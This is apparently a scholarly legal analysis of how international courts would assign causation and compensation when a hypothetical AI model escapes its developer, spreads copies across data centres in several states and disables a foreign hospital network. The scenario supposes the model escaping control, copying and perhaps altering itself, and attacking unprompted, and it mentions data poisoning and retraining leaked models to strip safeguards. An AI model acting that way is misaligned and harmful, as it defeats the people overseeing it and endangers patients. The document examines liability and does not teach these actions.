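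The Court refused to presume causation for climate change, as some governments wanted, but it also rejected other governments' argument that nobody could establish causation because the causes are so diffuse. State D therefore can't expect a presumption just because AI systems are hard to understand. But the Court also said that the causal link it requires may vary with the rule the state broke and with the nature and extent of the injury.

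### Serbia broke its duty but owed no money

In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice (2007) found by twelve votes to three that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide by not using its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces. The judges did not have to decide whether the killings at Srebrenica would have happened anyway, because the duty requires a state to act even if its efforts are unlikely to succeed.

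That question became "directly relevant" when the judges turned to compensation. They would accept the causal link only if they could conclude, with "a sufficient degree of certainty", that Serbia would have averted the genocide by acting lawfully. Serbia had significant means of influencing the Bosnian Serb leaders, but Bosnia had not shown that those means would have been enough. By thirteen votes to two, the Court held that the appropriate remedy was a declaration, not compensation.

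This reasoning is coherent but hard on claimants. A state that makes a half-hearted effort at prevention leaves some evidence of what a better one might have achieved. If claimants lose whenever they lack such evidence, a state that made no effort, and so left no evidence, is the least likely to pay.

In *Corfu Channel*, by contrast, Albania had to pay in full for failing to warn the British ships, although the judges never discussed whether the captains would have turned back. The judges hardly needed to, because a captain warned of a minefield ahead will normally stop, whereas a general may carry on despite an ally's objections. Causation by omission is easiest to prove when the missing step would have worked almost automatically.

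### Uganda had to disprove causation in Ituri

The Court took a different approach in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. In 2005 it held that Uganda was the occupying power in Ituri, a district in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and had failed to prevent abuses there by others, including rebel groups. When it assessed reparation in 2022, it held that Uganda owed reparation for an injury in Ituri unless Uganda showed that its failure had not caused that injury. Congo did not have to prove that a more vigilant Uganda would have prevented each injury. The Court did not shift the burden of proof in this way outside Ituri, even for harm done by rebels whom Uganda had supported.

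*Room to Sue?*, Foster's working paper on the climate opinion, reports that Congo sought about 13 billion dollars and the Court awarded 325 million, or 2.5%. The Court awarded three "global sums", round figures it sets when it cannot calculate a loss precisely: 225 million dollars for harm to people, 40 million for property and 60 million for natural resources. The evidence was poor. For example, Congo claimed 180,000 civilian deaths, and the Court settled on a range of 10,000 to 15,000.

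These global sums can help State D if the amount of its loss is uncertain, but not if it is unclear whether the breach caused the loss. The Court said a global sum may be appropriate when the evidence leaves no doubt that the wrongful act caused a proven injury but does not allow a precise valuation. In the same judgment, it awarded nothing for damage to Congo's economy as a whole, because Congo had not shown a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and that damage.

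Foster reads the climate opinion similarly. She thinks compensation may be possible even if nobody can say how much of a loss a state caused, as long as there is a "core" causal link. State D mostly has the reverse problem, since it knows what the hospital lost but has to prove the core link.

### Which case an AI escape resembles

Like Uganda, State C had authority over the relevant area, and its police could have entered the buildings where the copies were running. It was also at peace and on its own territory, which should have made its task easier than Uganda's.

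But the Court reversed the burden because Uganda was an occupying power, with special duties toward the people under its control. A government has no comparable role toward the customers of private data centres, and the Court has not extended the reversal beyond occupation. Extending it to every country with servers would also be hard to reconcile with the climate opinion, in which the judges refused to presume causation. A court would therefore probably apply the rule from the Bosnian case and make State D prove that a prompt response would have worked.

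State D can meet that rule more easily than Bosnia could. Serbia would have had to persuade or pressure commanders who might have ignored it. State C only had to disconnect machines, and a disconnected server can't attack anyone, whatever model is on it. It is still uncertain whether the police would have reached the servers in time and whether the copies would have moved elsewhere first.

State A's position looks much more like Serbia's because it could have acted only through the company. State D has to show that better supervision would have changed what the company did, and that this change would have kept the model from escaping. If each step is 75% likely, the chance of both is only about 56%.

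How easily a claimant can show that prevention would have worked depends on what State A failed to do. An enforced rule that test environments must have no internet connection would have blocked that route out, however the model behaved. The link is weaker for a failure to inspect, because an inspector might have noticed nothing. It is weaker still for a missing risk assessment, because the company could have written one and gone ahead with the test. The missing assessment may therefore be the hardest breach to connect to the loss, even though it is the easiest to prove.

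The comparison must also be with the conduct the law required. Due diligence calls for reasonable effort, so State D has to show that a reasonable response would have saved the hospital network, not just that the best police force in the world would have saved it.

### When the system makes its own choices

States A and C would both argue that the model attacked the hospital without anyone telling it to, and that nobody could have predicted this. This is an argument that the model's conduct broke the legal chain of causation between the state's failure and the loss. It doesn't affect the but-for test, because if the attack needed the servers in State C, it could not have happened without them, whoever or whatever chose the target.

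The International Law Commission explains in its commentary to Article 31 that causation in fact is necessary but not sufficient, because the law excludes losses that are too remote. Tribunals have expressed that limit as directness, foreseeability or proximity. The Commission adds that it may matter whether state organs caused the harm deliberately and whether the harm was of the kind the broken rule was meant to prevent, but it did not choose between these tests.

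Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, told the International Law Commission in July that tribunals have not settled on one test for causation. Investment tribunals, which hear claims by foreign investors against governments, have asked for a "sufficient causal link", for foreseeability or for a "proximate cause". The commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia concluded in 2007 that in many cases the wording makes no difference to the result. The wording could affect the result in a case about a runaway AI system.

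States A and C would prefer the **directness** test, because they could say that a loss is indirect whenever something else made the decision that led to it. *Corfu Channel* is a good answer to this, because Albania had to pay for all the damage even though somebody else had laid the mines on purpose. A duty to prevent harm always concerns what someone or something else might do. If that conduct broke the chain of causation, no breach of the duty could ever lead to compensation.

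**The purpose of the rule** also favours State D, because a duty to stop one's territory from being used against other states is meant to prevent attacks like this one. But this test can defeat a claim that passes the but-for test. Suppose State A had neglected to enforce its privacy law against the company, and that enforcing it would have closed the laboratory for a month and prevented the model's escape. State A's failure would then be a cause in fact, but State A should not have to pay for the hospital, because privacy law is not meant to contain dangerous models.

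Foreseeability is harder to apply. Marques argues that a state which deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision should answer for harm caused by the system's predictable behaviour. He extends this to interference by outsiders. Techniques such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, are so well documented that a state can't claim they were unforeseeable. In his view, only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation.

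Marques writes about states that choose to use such tools, and State C used none. His argument is persuasive for a government that introduces a risk itself, but it applies to States A and C only to the extent that they knew or should have known of the danger. His exception concerns outsiders who manipulate a system, not a system that finds a new method by itself. If any new method broke the chain of causation, states would be responsible for less as models became more inventive, which seems backwards.

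A better approach is to ask whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable, even if the particular conduct was not. British courts have long done this. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an unforeseeable explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable. In State D's case, the model may have used a flaw that no one had seen before, but an escaped model that attacks networks could be expected to break into somebody's computers and disable them.

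The result, however, depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. A year after *Hughes*, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the Court of Appeal treated an eruption as something different. The worker lost, although he had suffered burns like the claimant in *Hughes*.

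Neither case binds an international court, but an arbitral award from 1928 treats other people's decisions similarly. German troops had attacked Portuguese posts in Angola, and a local uprising followed. The tribunal held that Germany should have foreseen the uprising and so had to pay for the resulting losses, even though the rebels had made their own choices.

On this approach, State D's case against State C depends largely on what State C was warned about. If the warning reported that the copies were breaking into other organisations' networks, the attack on the hospital was the same type of harm, but if it reported only that they were using stolen accounts to rent computing power, State C could reasonably say that it expected only unpaid bills. The incidents of 2026 make it much harder for State A to call a break-in by an escaped model unforeseeable, at least if the model escaped after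 those incidents became public.

### Estimating the chance that a shutdown would have worked

Suppose State D sues only State C, and that the attack could not have succeeded without the copies in State C. State D's experts divide the practical doubts into two parts.

They estimate the first part from State C's record. Its police took servers offline within 48 hours in 14 of 16 earlier emergencies, which suggests a chance of about 88% that they would have done so here. To estimate the second, they load seized copies of the model into a closed simulation, disconnect the servers one after another, and see whether the copies transfer themselves elsewhere and attack anyway. The attack fails in 160 of 200 runs, or 80%. If the two parts are independent, the chance that the police would have acted promptly and saved the hospital network is 14/16 × 160/200, or 70%.

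Bosnia could not have run a simulation like that, because nobody can replay a war. But with 200 runs, the simulation's result has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. The copies might also behave differently in a simulation than they did on real servers, and State C would say that State D's experts had built the simulation to suit their client. The police record is even weaker evidence, because it covers only sixteen cases and possibly none of them involved 300 servers.

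Even if the court accepts the 70% figure, the award depends on which rule it applies. Under an all-or-nothing rule, State D receives full compensation if it proves causation to the required standard and nothing if it does not. If the court instead compensates State D for losing a 70% chance of rescue, it awards 70% of the damage.

The table compares the results. The third column covers ten identical hypothetical disasters, in which prompt state action would have saved seven hospital networks. The state's inaction therefore caused 700 million dollars of the total loss, though nobody can tell which seven networks prompt action would have saved. The last column gives the average gap between the award in one case and what a court with perfect knowledge would have ordered.

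| Rule | Award to State D | Total over ten such cases | Average error per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, with a standard well above 70% | 0 | 0 | 70 million |
| All or nothing, "more likely than not" | 100 million | 1,000 million | 30 million |
| Payment for the lost chance | 70 million | 700 million | 42 million |

Payment for the lost chance gives the right total across many cases but the wrong amount in each one, because State C's inaction cost State D either 100 million dollars or nothing. The ordinary civil standard has a smaller average error per case, 30 million dollars instead of 42 million, but the International Court of Justice probably requires more certainty than that standard does. Compared with a rule that would give State D nothing, payment for the lost chance reduces the average error from 70 million dollars to 42 million.

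### Authority for each rule

The all-or-nothing rule has better support at the Court. In the Bosnian case, the judges asked only whether Serbia *would* have averted the genocide. They did not discuss Serbia's chances of success or award anything for them. They did not expressly reject payment for a lost chance, but their result is hard to reconcile with it. *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (Paparinskis, 2024) lists only four cases in which the Court had awarded compensation by 2024, one in 1949 and three since 2012. None of those awards was for a lost chance.

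The required degree of certainty is less clear. The Court required a high level of certainty for the breach itself, and *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*, an article in the European Journal of International Law, considers that the right choice. For causation, the Court used the vaguer phrase "a sufficient degree of certainty" and quoted the classic rule from the 1928 *Factory at Chorzów* judgment that reparation should restore the situation that would "in all probability" have existed without the wrong. State D could add that the Court has since accepted a lower standard for reparation than for responsibility. Even so, a 70% chance that prevention would have worked probably falls short, because few people would call that "in all probability".

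National courts disagree about whether to compensate for a lost chance of avoiding harm. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), an English hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury, and prompt treatment would have had a 25% chance of preventing a lasting disability. The trial judge awarded him 25% of the damages for the disability, but the House of Lords awarded nothing for it because he would more likely than not have suffered it anyway. By the same logic, a claimant who lost a 70% chance of avoiding the disability would recover in full. French courts do compensate for lost chances, including in medical cases. Given this disagreement, State D could hardly argue that compensation for lost chances is a general principle of law common to national systems.

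Outside the Court, the UNIDROIT Principles, an influential set of model rules for international commercial contracts, also allow compensation for a lost chance in proportion to its probability. In *Bilcon v. Canada* (2019), investors complained that Canada had assessed their planned quarry unfairly and then refused it. The arbitrators were not satisfied that a fair assessment would have led to approval, so they rejected the investors' claim for more than 440 million US dollars in lost profits. They awarded 7 million for the lost opportunity of a fair assessment. This may be State D's best precedent, because the tribunal compensated for a chance after finding the main causal link unproven. But the tribunal did not calculate the award by multiplying the expected profits by a percentage, so the case supports some compensation for State D, though not necessarily 70 million dollars.

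The European Court of Human Rights also uses a less strict test for omissions. In *E. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2002), social services had failed to protect four children from an abusive stepfather. It was enough for the court that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", without proof that they would have stopped the abuse. The court uses this test mainly to decide whether a state broke its duty, which State D can already prove against State C, but in this case it also awarded the victims compensation.

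If a court did award compensation for lost chances, it would need to set a minimum probability. Otherwise State D could demand 2 million dollars from any government that had a 2% chance of stopping the attack. French law requires the lost chance to be real and serious, which would exclude such claims.

State D may also be able to avoid the issue for part of its loss. Suppose $40 million of the damage came after the first day of the attack, while the copies kept the hospital offline. By then the hospital's logs showed which servers were sending the commands, and the experts are 95% sure that disconnecting those servers would have let the hospital restart. State D could then prove causation for that $40 million even under a strict standard, and would need a more generous rule only for the other $60 million.

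### What the International Law Commission has still to decide

*Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*, Shao's critique of how international law sets compensation, describes the rules that State D has to rely on as "strikingly thin and abstract". The International Law Commission took up compensation in 2025 and appointed one of its members, Mārtiņš Paparinskis, as Special Rapporteur. His 2024 proposal would have the Commission consider the difference between factual and legal causation, the effect of several simultaneous causes, and the victim's own efforts to limit the damage. It also mentions the global sums in the Congo case, over which the judges had disagreed, and the effect of occupation on the causal link. It lists lost profits as an issue but does not mention lost chances.

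The main disagreement is about whether the test for causation should depend on which duty the state broke. Paparinskis's proposal is based on the assumption that the same rules on reparation apply to every duty, unless there is a special rule. Oyarzábal doubts that one set of rules could be useful for investment, human rights, environmental harm and war, and relies on the climate opinion to say that causation cannot be separated from the duty.

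Whether the test can vary is the most important open point for State D. A state breaches a duty to prevent harm by doing too little, so every claim for compensation raises the question of what more effort would have achieved. If the test can vary, State D can argue for a less strict one, such as a real prospect of success, because a stricter test would leave many victims of proven breaches with only a declaration. If the test is uniform, State C will say that the Bosnian case already settles which test applies.

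Oyarzábal's argument seems stronger, since the Court has treated Ituri differently from the rest of Congo because of Uganda's duties as an occupier. But even if the test can vary, that doesn't settle how it should vary for AI. A government could reply that the ban on genocide is among the gravest duties in international law, and that it would be odd to require less proof of causation for a careless response to a computer incident.

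Oyarzábal wants the Commission to explain how directness, foreseeability and proximity relate, when each one governs and what standard of proof each requires, rather than choose between them. With an answer on the standard of proof, State D would know whether 70% is enough. He also points to Judge Yusuf's declaration in the *Diallo* case, in which the Court refused compensation for lost earnings that Guinea had not properly documented. Yusuf would have had the Court set the amount on equitable grounds where the injury and the causal link were established and only the exact amount was unproved. Like the global sums, that would not help a claimant whose causal link is in doubt.

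None of this will be settled soon. The International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that members discussed Paparinskis's first report from 7 to 14 July, but not that they sent any draft rules to the drafting committee. States could comment in late October, when the UN General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, had the *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026) on its agenda. For now, State D should claim the full 100 million dollars and, in the alternative, 70 million for the lost chance.

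## Dividing causation among many states, companies and copies

The 70% estimate depends on the assumption that the attack could not have succeeded without the copies in State C. That may be false, because State C hosted only 300 of the 1,000 copies. If the other 700 could have disabled the hospital network on their own, even the fastest police response would have made no difference.

To isolate this problem, assume that States A, B and C all broke their duties, although this is doubtful for State B, which received no warning. Assume also that each host state could have shut down every copy on its territory in time, and that proper supervision by State A would have prevented the escape.

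### Where the but-for test breaks down

Suppose that any 200 copies were enough to disable the network. If only State B had shut down its 600 copies, 400 would have remained. If only State C had shut down its 300, 700 would have remained. The network would still have failed in both cases, so under the but-for test neither state caused the loss. Yet if both had shut down their copies, as the law required, only the 100 that nobody located would have remained. The hospital would have stayed online, and State D would have been saved 100 million dollars. Lawyers call this overdetermination, which means that several causes were each enough to produce the same loss.

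If the attack had instead needed 750 copies, removing either state's copies would have left too few. Both states would then be but-for causes, and either could have saved the hospital on its own.

A host state is a but-for cause only if the attack needed more copies than would have remained without that state's. For State B that means more than 400 copies, and for State C more than 700. State C would try to prove that the model was so capable that a few hundred copies were enough, while State D would argue that the attack needed nearly all the copies. State D's experts could rerun the attack in a closed simulation with fewer and fewer copies. But if they concluded that the attack needed between 650 and 750, they could not say whether State C was a cause of the whole loss or of none of it.

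There may also be no threshold, so that the loss rises with every copy. If each copy attacked different machines and did about 100,000 dollars of damage, State B's copies account for 60 million dollars, State C's for 30 million and the unlocated ones for 10 million. The but-for test works well here, because without State C's copies the loss would have been 30 million dollars smaller.

No copies would have existed without State A's failure, so State A is a but-for cause of the full 100 million dollars, however many copies the attack needed.

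### Asking whether a cause was part of a sufficient set

Tort scholars have developed another test for duplicate causes. Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, called it the NESS test in 1985, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It has three steps:

1. Find a set of conditions that were really present and that together were enough to produce the loss.
2. Take the suspected cause out of the set.
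3. If the rest of the set is no longer enough, the suspected cause contributed to the loss.

If 200 copies were enough, State C's 300 form a sufficient set by themselves. Without them that set is empty, so State C contributed. State B contributed for the same reason. The 100 unlocated copies did not contribute, because they were not enough alone and either state's copies were enough without them. The table applies both tests to the three groups of copies and adds a middle case.

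| Copies the attack needed | But-for causes | Causes under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | State B's and State C's |
| 650 | State B's | State B's, State C's and the unlocated copies |
| 750 | State B's and State C's | State B's and State C's |

The middle row shows how much State C's position can change. If the attack needed 650 copies, State B's 600 were 50 too few, and either State C's copies or the unlocated ones could supply the rest. So State C is a cause under the NESS test but not under the but-for test.

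Plakokefalos (2015), in *Causation in the law of state responsibility and the problem of overdetermination*, uses "overdetermination" more broadly, for any harm with several causes, including natural events and the victim's own conduct. He argues for clear causal tests in state responsibility largely because, in his view, international courts have handled causation so confusingly that their decisions on it are unconvincing. If courts chose a test and applied it openly, the parties would know what to prove and could better predict the result. This seems right for State D. Before its experts run a simulation, they need to know whether it should test the effect of removing State C's copies or test whether those copies alone were enough to cause the harm.

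One weakness of the NESS test is that it has no rule for whether a court should count copies in groups or individually, and the choice can change the result. The table treats each group as a single block, so the unlocated copies count as a cause if the attack needed 650 copies but not if it needed 200 or 750. If a court treats each copy separately, every copy counts as a cause in every row, because any copy can belong to a set of exactly the required size. A country that hosted one copy would then be a cause of the hospital's failure.

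The test also depends on knowing which copies took part. Suppose the copies in State B disabled the network within a minute, while those in State C could have disabled it but were idle. A court can exclude State C's copies only if the hospital's or hosting companies' logs show which servers sent the damaging commands.

The hardest problem arises if State B did nothing wrong because it did not know about its 600 copies and so had no duty to stop them. Those copies would have disabled the hospital even if State C had obeyed the law. State C is still a cause under the NESS test, because its own copies form a sufficient set. But reparation is supposed to put State D in the position it would have been in without the wrong, and its hospital would still have been offline.

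In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin. Either fire alone would have destroyed the claimant's timber. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, but indicated that it would have decided differently if the railway had shown that the other fire had an innocent cause. This seems a sensible compromise. State C would escape liability only by proving that State B's inaction was lawful, and State D would not have to prove that it was unlawful.

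### What international law says about several wrongdoers

Article 47 of the Articles on State Responsibility applies when several states are responsible for the *same* wrongful act, such as when two governments run an operation together. The injured state may invoke the responsibility of each, but can't recover more in total than it lost. The article leaves open whether a state that pays can claim some of the money back from the others.

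State A's failure to supervise a company and State C's failure to answer a warning are separate wrongs, so Article 47 does not directly apply. The International Law Commission explains that each state's responsibility then depends on its own conduct and obligations. According to the Commission's commentary to Article 31, international practice does not support reducing reparation because another cause contributed to the injury, except where the victim was at fault. A state that breaks the law owes reparation for all the consequences that are not too remote, except for any part of the injury shown to have a separate cause.

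*Corfu Channel* is the Commission's main example, because the Court ordered Albania to pay the full claim although somebody else had laid the mines. James Crawford, the Special Rapporteur who saw the Articles through to completion, observed that nobody in that case had suggested reducing Albania's responsibility because of the minelayers. Crawford (2000), in *Third report on State responsibility*, concluded that a state's responsibility does not diminish because another state is also responsible. He acknowledged that there was little authority for this. He also warned against importing from national law the term "joint and several liability", under which a claimant may collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, because its meaning varies between legal systems.

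*Corfu Channel* does not settle the case in which 200 copies were enough, because the mines and the missing warning were both needed for the ships to be harmed. In the Commission's other main example, the seizure of the embassy in Tehran, the students' attack and the authorities' failure to stop it also worked together. Neither case resolves how a court should treat causes that would each have been enough alone.

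The compensation commission that the UN set up after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait dealt with a closer case. Some businesses had lost money because of both the invasion and the UN trade embargo that followed. The commission treated the two as parallel causes and held that Iraq could owe compensation for the full loss, even though the embargo was lawful. This helps State D answer the argument that State B's innocence excuses State C. But Iraq's invasion had brought about the embargo, whereas State C had nothing to do with the copies in State B.

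In 2022, when the International Court of Justice assessed what Uganda owed Congo, it accepted two approaches to injuries with several causes. In some situations, as in *Corfu Channel*, one actor owes full reparation even though others contributed to the injury. In others, a court should allocate responsibility for parts of the injury among the actors. The judges gave little guidance on how to tell these situations apart. Part of Congo's claim concerned the city of Kisangani, where Ugandan troops had fought troops from Rwanda, which was not a party to the case.

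The most natural way to reconcile the two approaches is to ask whether the loss can be divided. If each copy did its own damage, a court can attribute 30 million dollars to State C's copies. But if the network failed all at once when enough copies attacked it, the court cannot attribute any part of the failure to a particular copy.

### One state among many

The Court's climate opinion of July 2025 dealt with far more contributors than there are in State D's case. The Court said that an injured state may invoke one state's responsibility without invoking that of every other state that may be responsible. It was answering some governments' argument that nobody could single out one state when all of them emit greenhouse gases. The Court also noted that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions.

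Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, notes two other points that would help State D. A state may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, which resembles the claim against State A. And even an activity that is insignificant in isolation can trigger the duty to prevent harm, because such activities are judged by their combined effect. State C therefore could not argue in its defence that 300 copies were too few to matter.

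The opinion establishes that one contributor among many can be responsible, but it does not divide compensation among them. A court would need another basis for deciding how much State C should pay.

*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest proposal on that question. It contains 15 principles, written by a group of international lawyers, for injuries that a court cannot divide. Under Principle 10, each responsible state owes full reparation for such an injury unless its contribution was negligible. The Principles are not binding, and their drafters deliberately did not separate existing law from proposals for developing it.

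They distinguish between "concurrent" contributions, each of which could have caused the whole injury, and "cumulative" ones, which caused it only in combination. They recognise that the but-for test fails for concurrent contributions. For cumulative ones, they offer a choice between a version of the NESS test and a test of "material contribution", which a state meets if its conduct played more than a minimal role. They also cover mixtures of the two, with an example in which pollution from 15 states is enough to wipe out a species and five other states add more. The five share responsibility because their pollution could have been necessary if some of the 15 had polluted less.

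Nollkaemper and colleagues seem to put one of their examples of concurrent contributions in the wrong category. In 2011 a boat carrying 72 people to the Italian island of Lampedusa ran out of fuel and drifted for about two weeks, and only 11 survived. Italy and Malta both had vessels in the area and received distress signals. Nollkaemper and colleagues argue that each state's failure to attempt a rescue was enough to cause the deaths. But if either state had rescued the passengers, the other's failure would have done no harm. Each failure was therefore necessary and neither was sufficient, as with States B and C when the attack needed 750 copies. When it needed only 200, both states would have had to act to protect the hospital, so either one's failure was enough to cause the harm. State D can rely on the ordinary but-for test in cases like Lampedusa, and needs the more controversial NESS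 test only when 200 copies were enough.

The main argument for Principle 10 is that it protects victims. International courts have limited jurisdiction, so an injured state may be able to sue only one of those responsible. Nollkaemper and colleagues think the injured state should not have to work out how much of the damage each responsible party caused. They cite Judge Simma, who found in the *Oil Platforms* case that joint and several liability is common enough in national legal systems to count as a general principle of law. Simma was writing only for himself, and described his survey of national law as modest.

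### Paying for the whole or paying a share

The table compares the most State D could recover, in millions of dollars, if all three states broke their duties. In the last row, a court splits the damage each copy did equally between the developer state and the host state. That formula is only an illustration, since counting copies can't show how much of the blame belongs to the state they escaped from.

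| Rule | State A | State B | State C | Total recoverable | If only State C can be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is indivisible, and each state owes all of it | up to 100 | up to 100 | up to 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The loss rises with each copy, and each state owes all the damage it caused | up to 100 | up to 60 | up to 30 | 100 | 30 |
| A court divides the damage by each copy between developer state and host state | 50 | 30 | 15 | 95 | 15 |

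The choice of rule matters most in the last column. States seldom go bankrupt, but they often refuse to accept a court's jurisdiction. Full liability makes State C bear the risk that nobody can sue States A and B, while division makes State D bear it. The earlier doubts about prevention could reduce the award further. If a court gave State D 70% of State C's 30 million dollars for the lost chance of rescue, the award would be 21 million dollars.

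Under full liability, State C would at least have a claim against the others. Principle 12 gives a state that has paid in full a right of recourse, but that state has to justify the amount it claims and find a court that can hear the case. If State B did nothing wrong, only State A is left to contribute.

Under a 1972 treaty on damage by space objects, if two states' satellites collide and injure a third state, the injured state can claim full compensation from either. The two then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish how much each was at fault. States could adopt the same rules for AI, but a court could not apply the space treaty to State D's claim.

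When all the responsible states are before the same court, it can divide the compensation among them. The European Court of Human Rights did this in 2011 after Belgium sent an asylum seeker back to Greece, where he suffered inhumane conditions. It ordered both states to pay him, and Belgium had to pay considerably more.

A court that has only one state before it may award only part of the loss because the victims might have suffered the harm even without that state's breach. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held the Dutch state liable to relatives of men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sheltered in their compound near Srebrenica. The peacekeepers had not given the men the choice of staying. The court put their chance of escaping the Bosnian Serb forces, if they had stayed, at 10%, and limited the state's liability to 10% of the loss. This limit reflected the chance the men had lost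 through the Dutch failure, not the guilt of the killers or of the United Nations.

A strong argument for dividing liability is that State C's failure let only 300 of the 1,000 copies run. If the damage rose with each copy, charging State C for all of it would make it pay for harm it could not have stopped. The argument fails if the attack needed 750 copies, because State C could have prevented the entire loss by shutting down its 300, leaving only 700. Full liability is then hard to call unfair, even though other states were also at fault.

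The case in which 200 copies were enough is the hardest. If State B also broke its duty, full liability still seems better than letting each wrongdoer escape liability by blaming the other. If State B was innocent, full liability would make State C pay for a loss that State A, but not State C, could have prevented.

### Who pays for the copies nobody found

If the loss rises with each copy, the 100 unlocated copies caused 10 million dollars of damage. State D has no host state to claim that sum from, but it can claim it from State A if it proves that those copies came from the same escape. State A's failure let them out, so under the but-for test it owes the full sum wherever they ran.

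If State A can't be sued, State D could cite the *Zafiro* case of 1925. The crew of an American supply ship had looted British-owned property in the Philippines, and local insurgents probably had too. Nobody could tell who had taken what. The tribunal held that Britain did not have to prove exactly which losses the crew had caused. Because the crew had taken a substantial part in the looting, the tribunal made the United States pay for all the losses, but it refused to add interest because others had done a considerable share of the damage.

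By analogy, State C would owe the 10 million dollars unless it showed that the unlocated copies were somewhere else. That is less harsh than it sounds, because some of the copies may well have been in State C, and its hosting companies hold the records that could settle the matter. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the looters in the *Zafiro* case had mixed their damage together at one site, whereas State D's figures already separate each group's damage.

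National courts have divided losses in similar situations. Women in California sued the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but often could not tell which company had made the pills. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. In 1988 it held that each company owed only its own share, so a claimant could not recover the share of a company that had disappeared. Under that rule, State D would bear the 10 million dollars itself.

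The same numbers can arise if one copy did all the damage and nobody knows which. If every copy was equally likely to have done it, there is a 60% chance that the copy responsible ran in State B, a 30% chance that it ran in State C and a 10% chance that it ran somewhere unknown. Krupa-Lipińska (2016) reviews how European tort law deals with such defendants and prefers proportional liability, the solution in the Principles of European Tort Law, an academic restatement. State C would then owe 30 million dollars. But the 30% is now the chance that State C's copies did any of the damage, whereas before it was the share of the damage that they certainly did. An international court that hesitates to compensate for lost chances would probably hesitate here too.

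### Companies and the hospital itself

Private companies also contributed. The developer lost control of the model, and hosting companies rented out the servers. State A might argue that the developer was mainly to blame and that its own share should be small.

The International Law Commission rejects the argument that a state owes less compensation when private people also contributed to the harm. It reasons that another state's wrong does not reduce the compensation, and that the case for a reduction is even weaker with private people, because there may be no other state answerable for them. In the Tehran case, Iran was fully responsible for the hostages' detention from the moment it failed to protect the embassy, although the students had acted independently at first.

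Compensation paid by a company reduces what a state can claim. If the developer settles with the hospital for 40 million dollars, State D can claim only the remaining 60 million on the hospital's behalf, because nobody may recover the same loss twice. State D's lawyers would therefore have to coordinate their claim with lawsuits in national courts, where the hospital can sue the developer directly.

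The hospital's own mistakes are the main exception to full reparation. Under Article 39, a court takes account of negligence by the injured state or anyone on whose behalf it claims. If the hospital had ignored a security update for months, a court might cut the award by, say, 20%, leaving 80 million dollars. The Commission adds that even an innocent victim must act reasonably to limit its loss. If the hospital had working backups but took an extra week to use them, State D could not recover the losses from that week.

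### Copies altered after they left the developer

So far we have assumed that all the copies are identical. But before the attack, somebody may have retrained some of them, or some may have altered themselves.

Differences between copies can change the count. Suppose only 250 copies had been altered in a way that let them get through the hospital's defences, with 240 in State B and 10 in State C. If the attack needed any 200 of them, State B could have stopped it alone, but State C could not. Counting only the altered copies, State C's share falls from 30% to 4%. An investigator who recorded the copies' locations but did not preserve each copy's weights could not discover this.

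State A's causal role depends on whether the alteration broke the link between the escape and the attack. An ancestry test on the weights may show that the altered copy descends from the company's model, but not that the company's model would have attacked a hospital. State D's experts could run both versions in the same simulation. If the original attacks about as often as the altered copy, the alteration made little difference. If the original almost never attacks, the alteration was probably necessary for the attack. The escape was still necessary as well, because nobody could have altered the copy if it had not escaped.

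State A therefore remains a cause in fact, and the remaining dispute is about the legal limits on causation. Under the Court's usual requirement of a "sufficiently direct" link, State A could argue that whoever retrained the copies came between its failure and the damage. *Causation in the Law of State Responsibility*, an article in the British Yearbook of International Law, argues that foreseeability would be a better standard than directness. That seems right for this problem at least, because a court could ask whether State A should have expected someone to alter an escaped model. People routinely retrain models they can download, often to remove safeguards, so a regulator had good reason to expect them to do the same to a leaked one.

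The answer might differ if the alteration gave the model a skill its developer had no reason to expect, or if a foreign intelligence service had retrained the model to attack hospitals. In the second case, State D would also have a direct claim against that service's government if it could identify the service.

### When the other states are absent

State D may be able to bring only State C before the International Court of Justice. State C could then object that the Court can't decide the case without judging States A and B, which have not consented.

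The objection comes from the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954. German forces had taken gold belonging to Albania's national bank from Rome in 1943, and after the war France, Britain and the United States had to decide who should get it. Italy claimed it as compensation for property Albania had seized. Britain wanted it as part payment of the damages Albania owed it from the Corfu Channel case. The Court refused to rule on Italy's claim, because it would first have had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania was not a party.

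In 1995 Portugal's case against Australia failed under the same rule. Portugal had sued over Australia's treaty with Indonesia on the seabed off East Timor. The Court could not judge Australia's conduct without deciding whether Indonesia had been entitled to make the treaty, and Indonesia had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

*Nauru v. Australia* (1992) sets the limit on this rule. Australia, New Zealand and Britain had jointly administered Nauru, where phosphate mining ruined much of the land, but Nauru sued only Australia. Australia argued that any judgment against it would also be a judgment against its two partners. The Court let the case proceed because it could decide on Australia's responsibility without first deciding on its partners'. It left open whether Australia would owe all the damages or only a part. The parties settled before the Court reached that question. Australia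 agreed to pay an amount corresponding to Nauru's full claim, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed.

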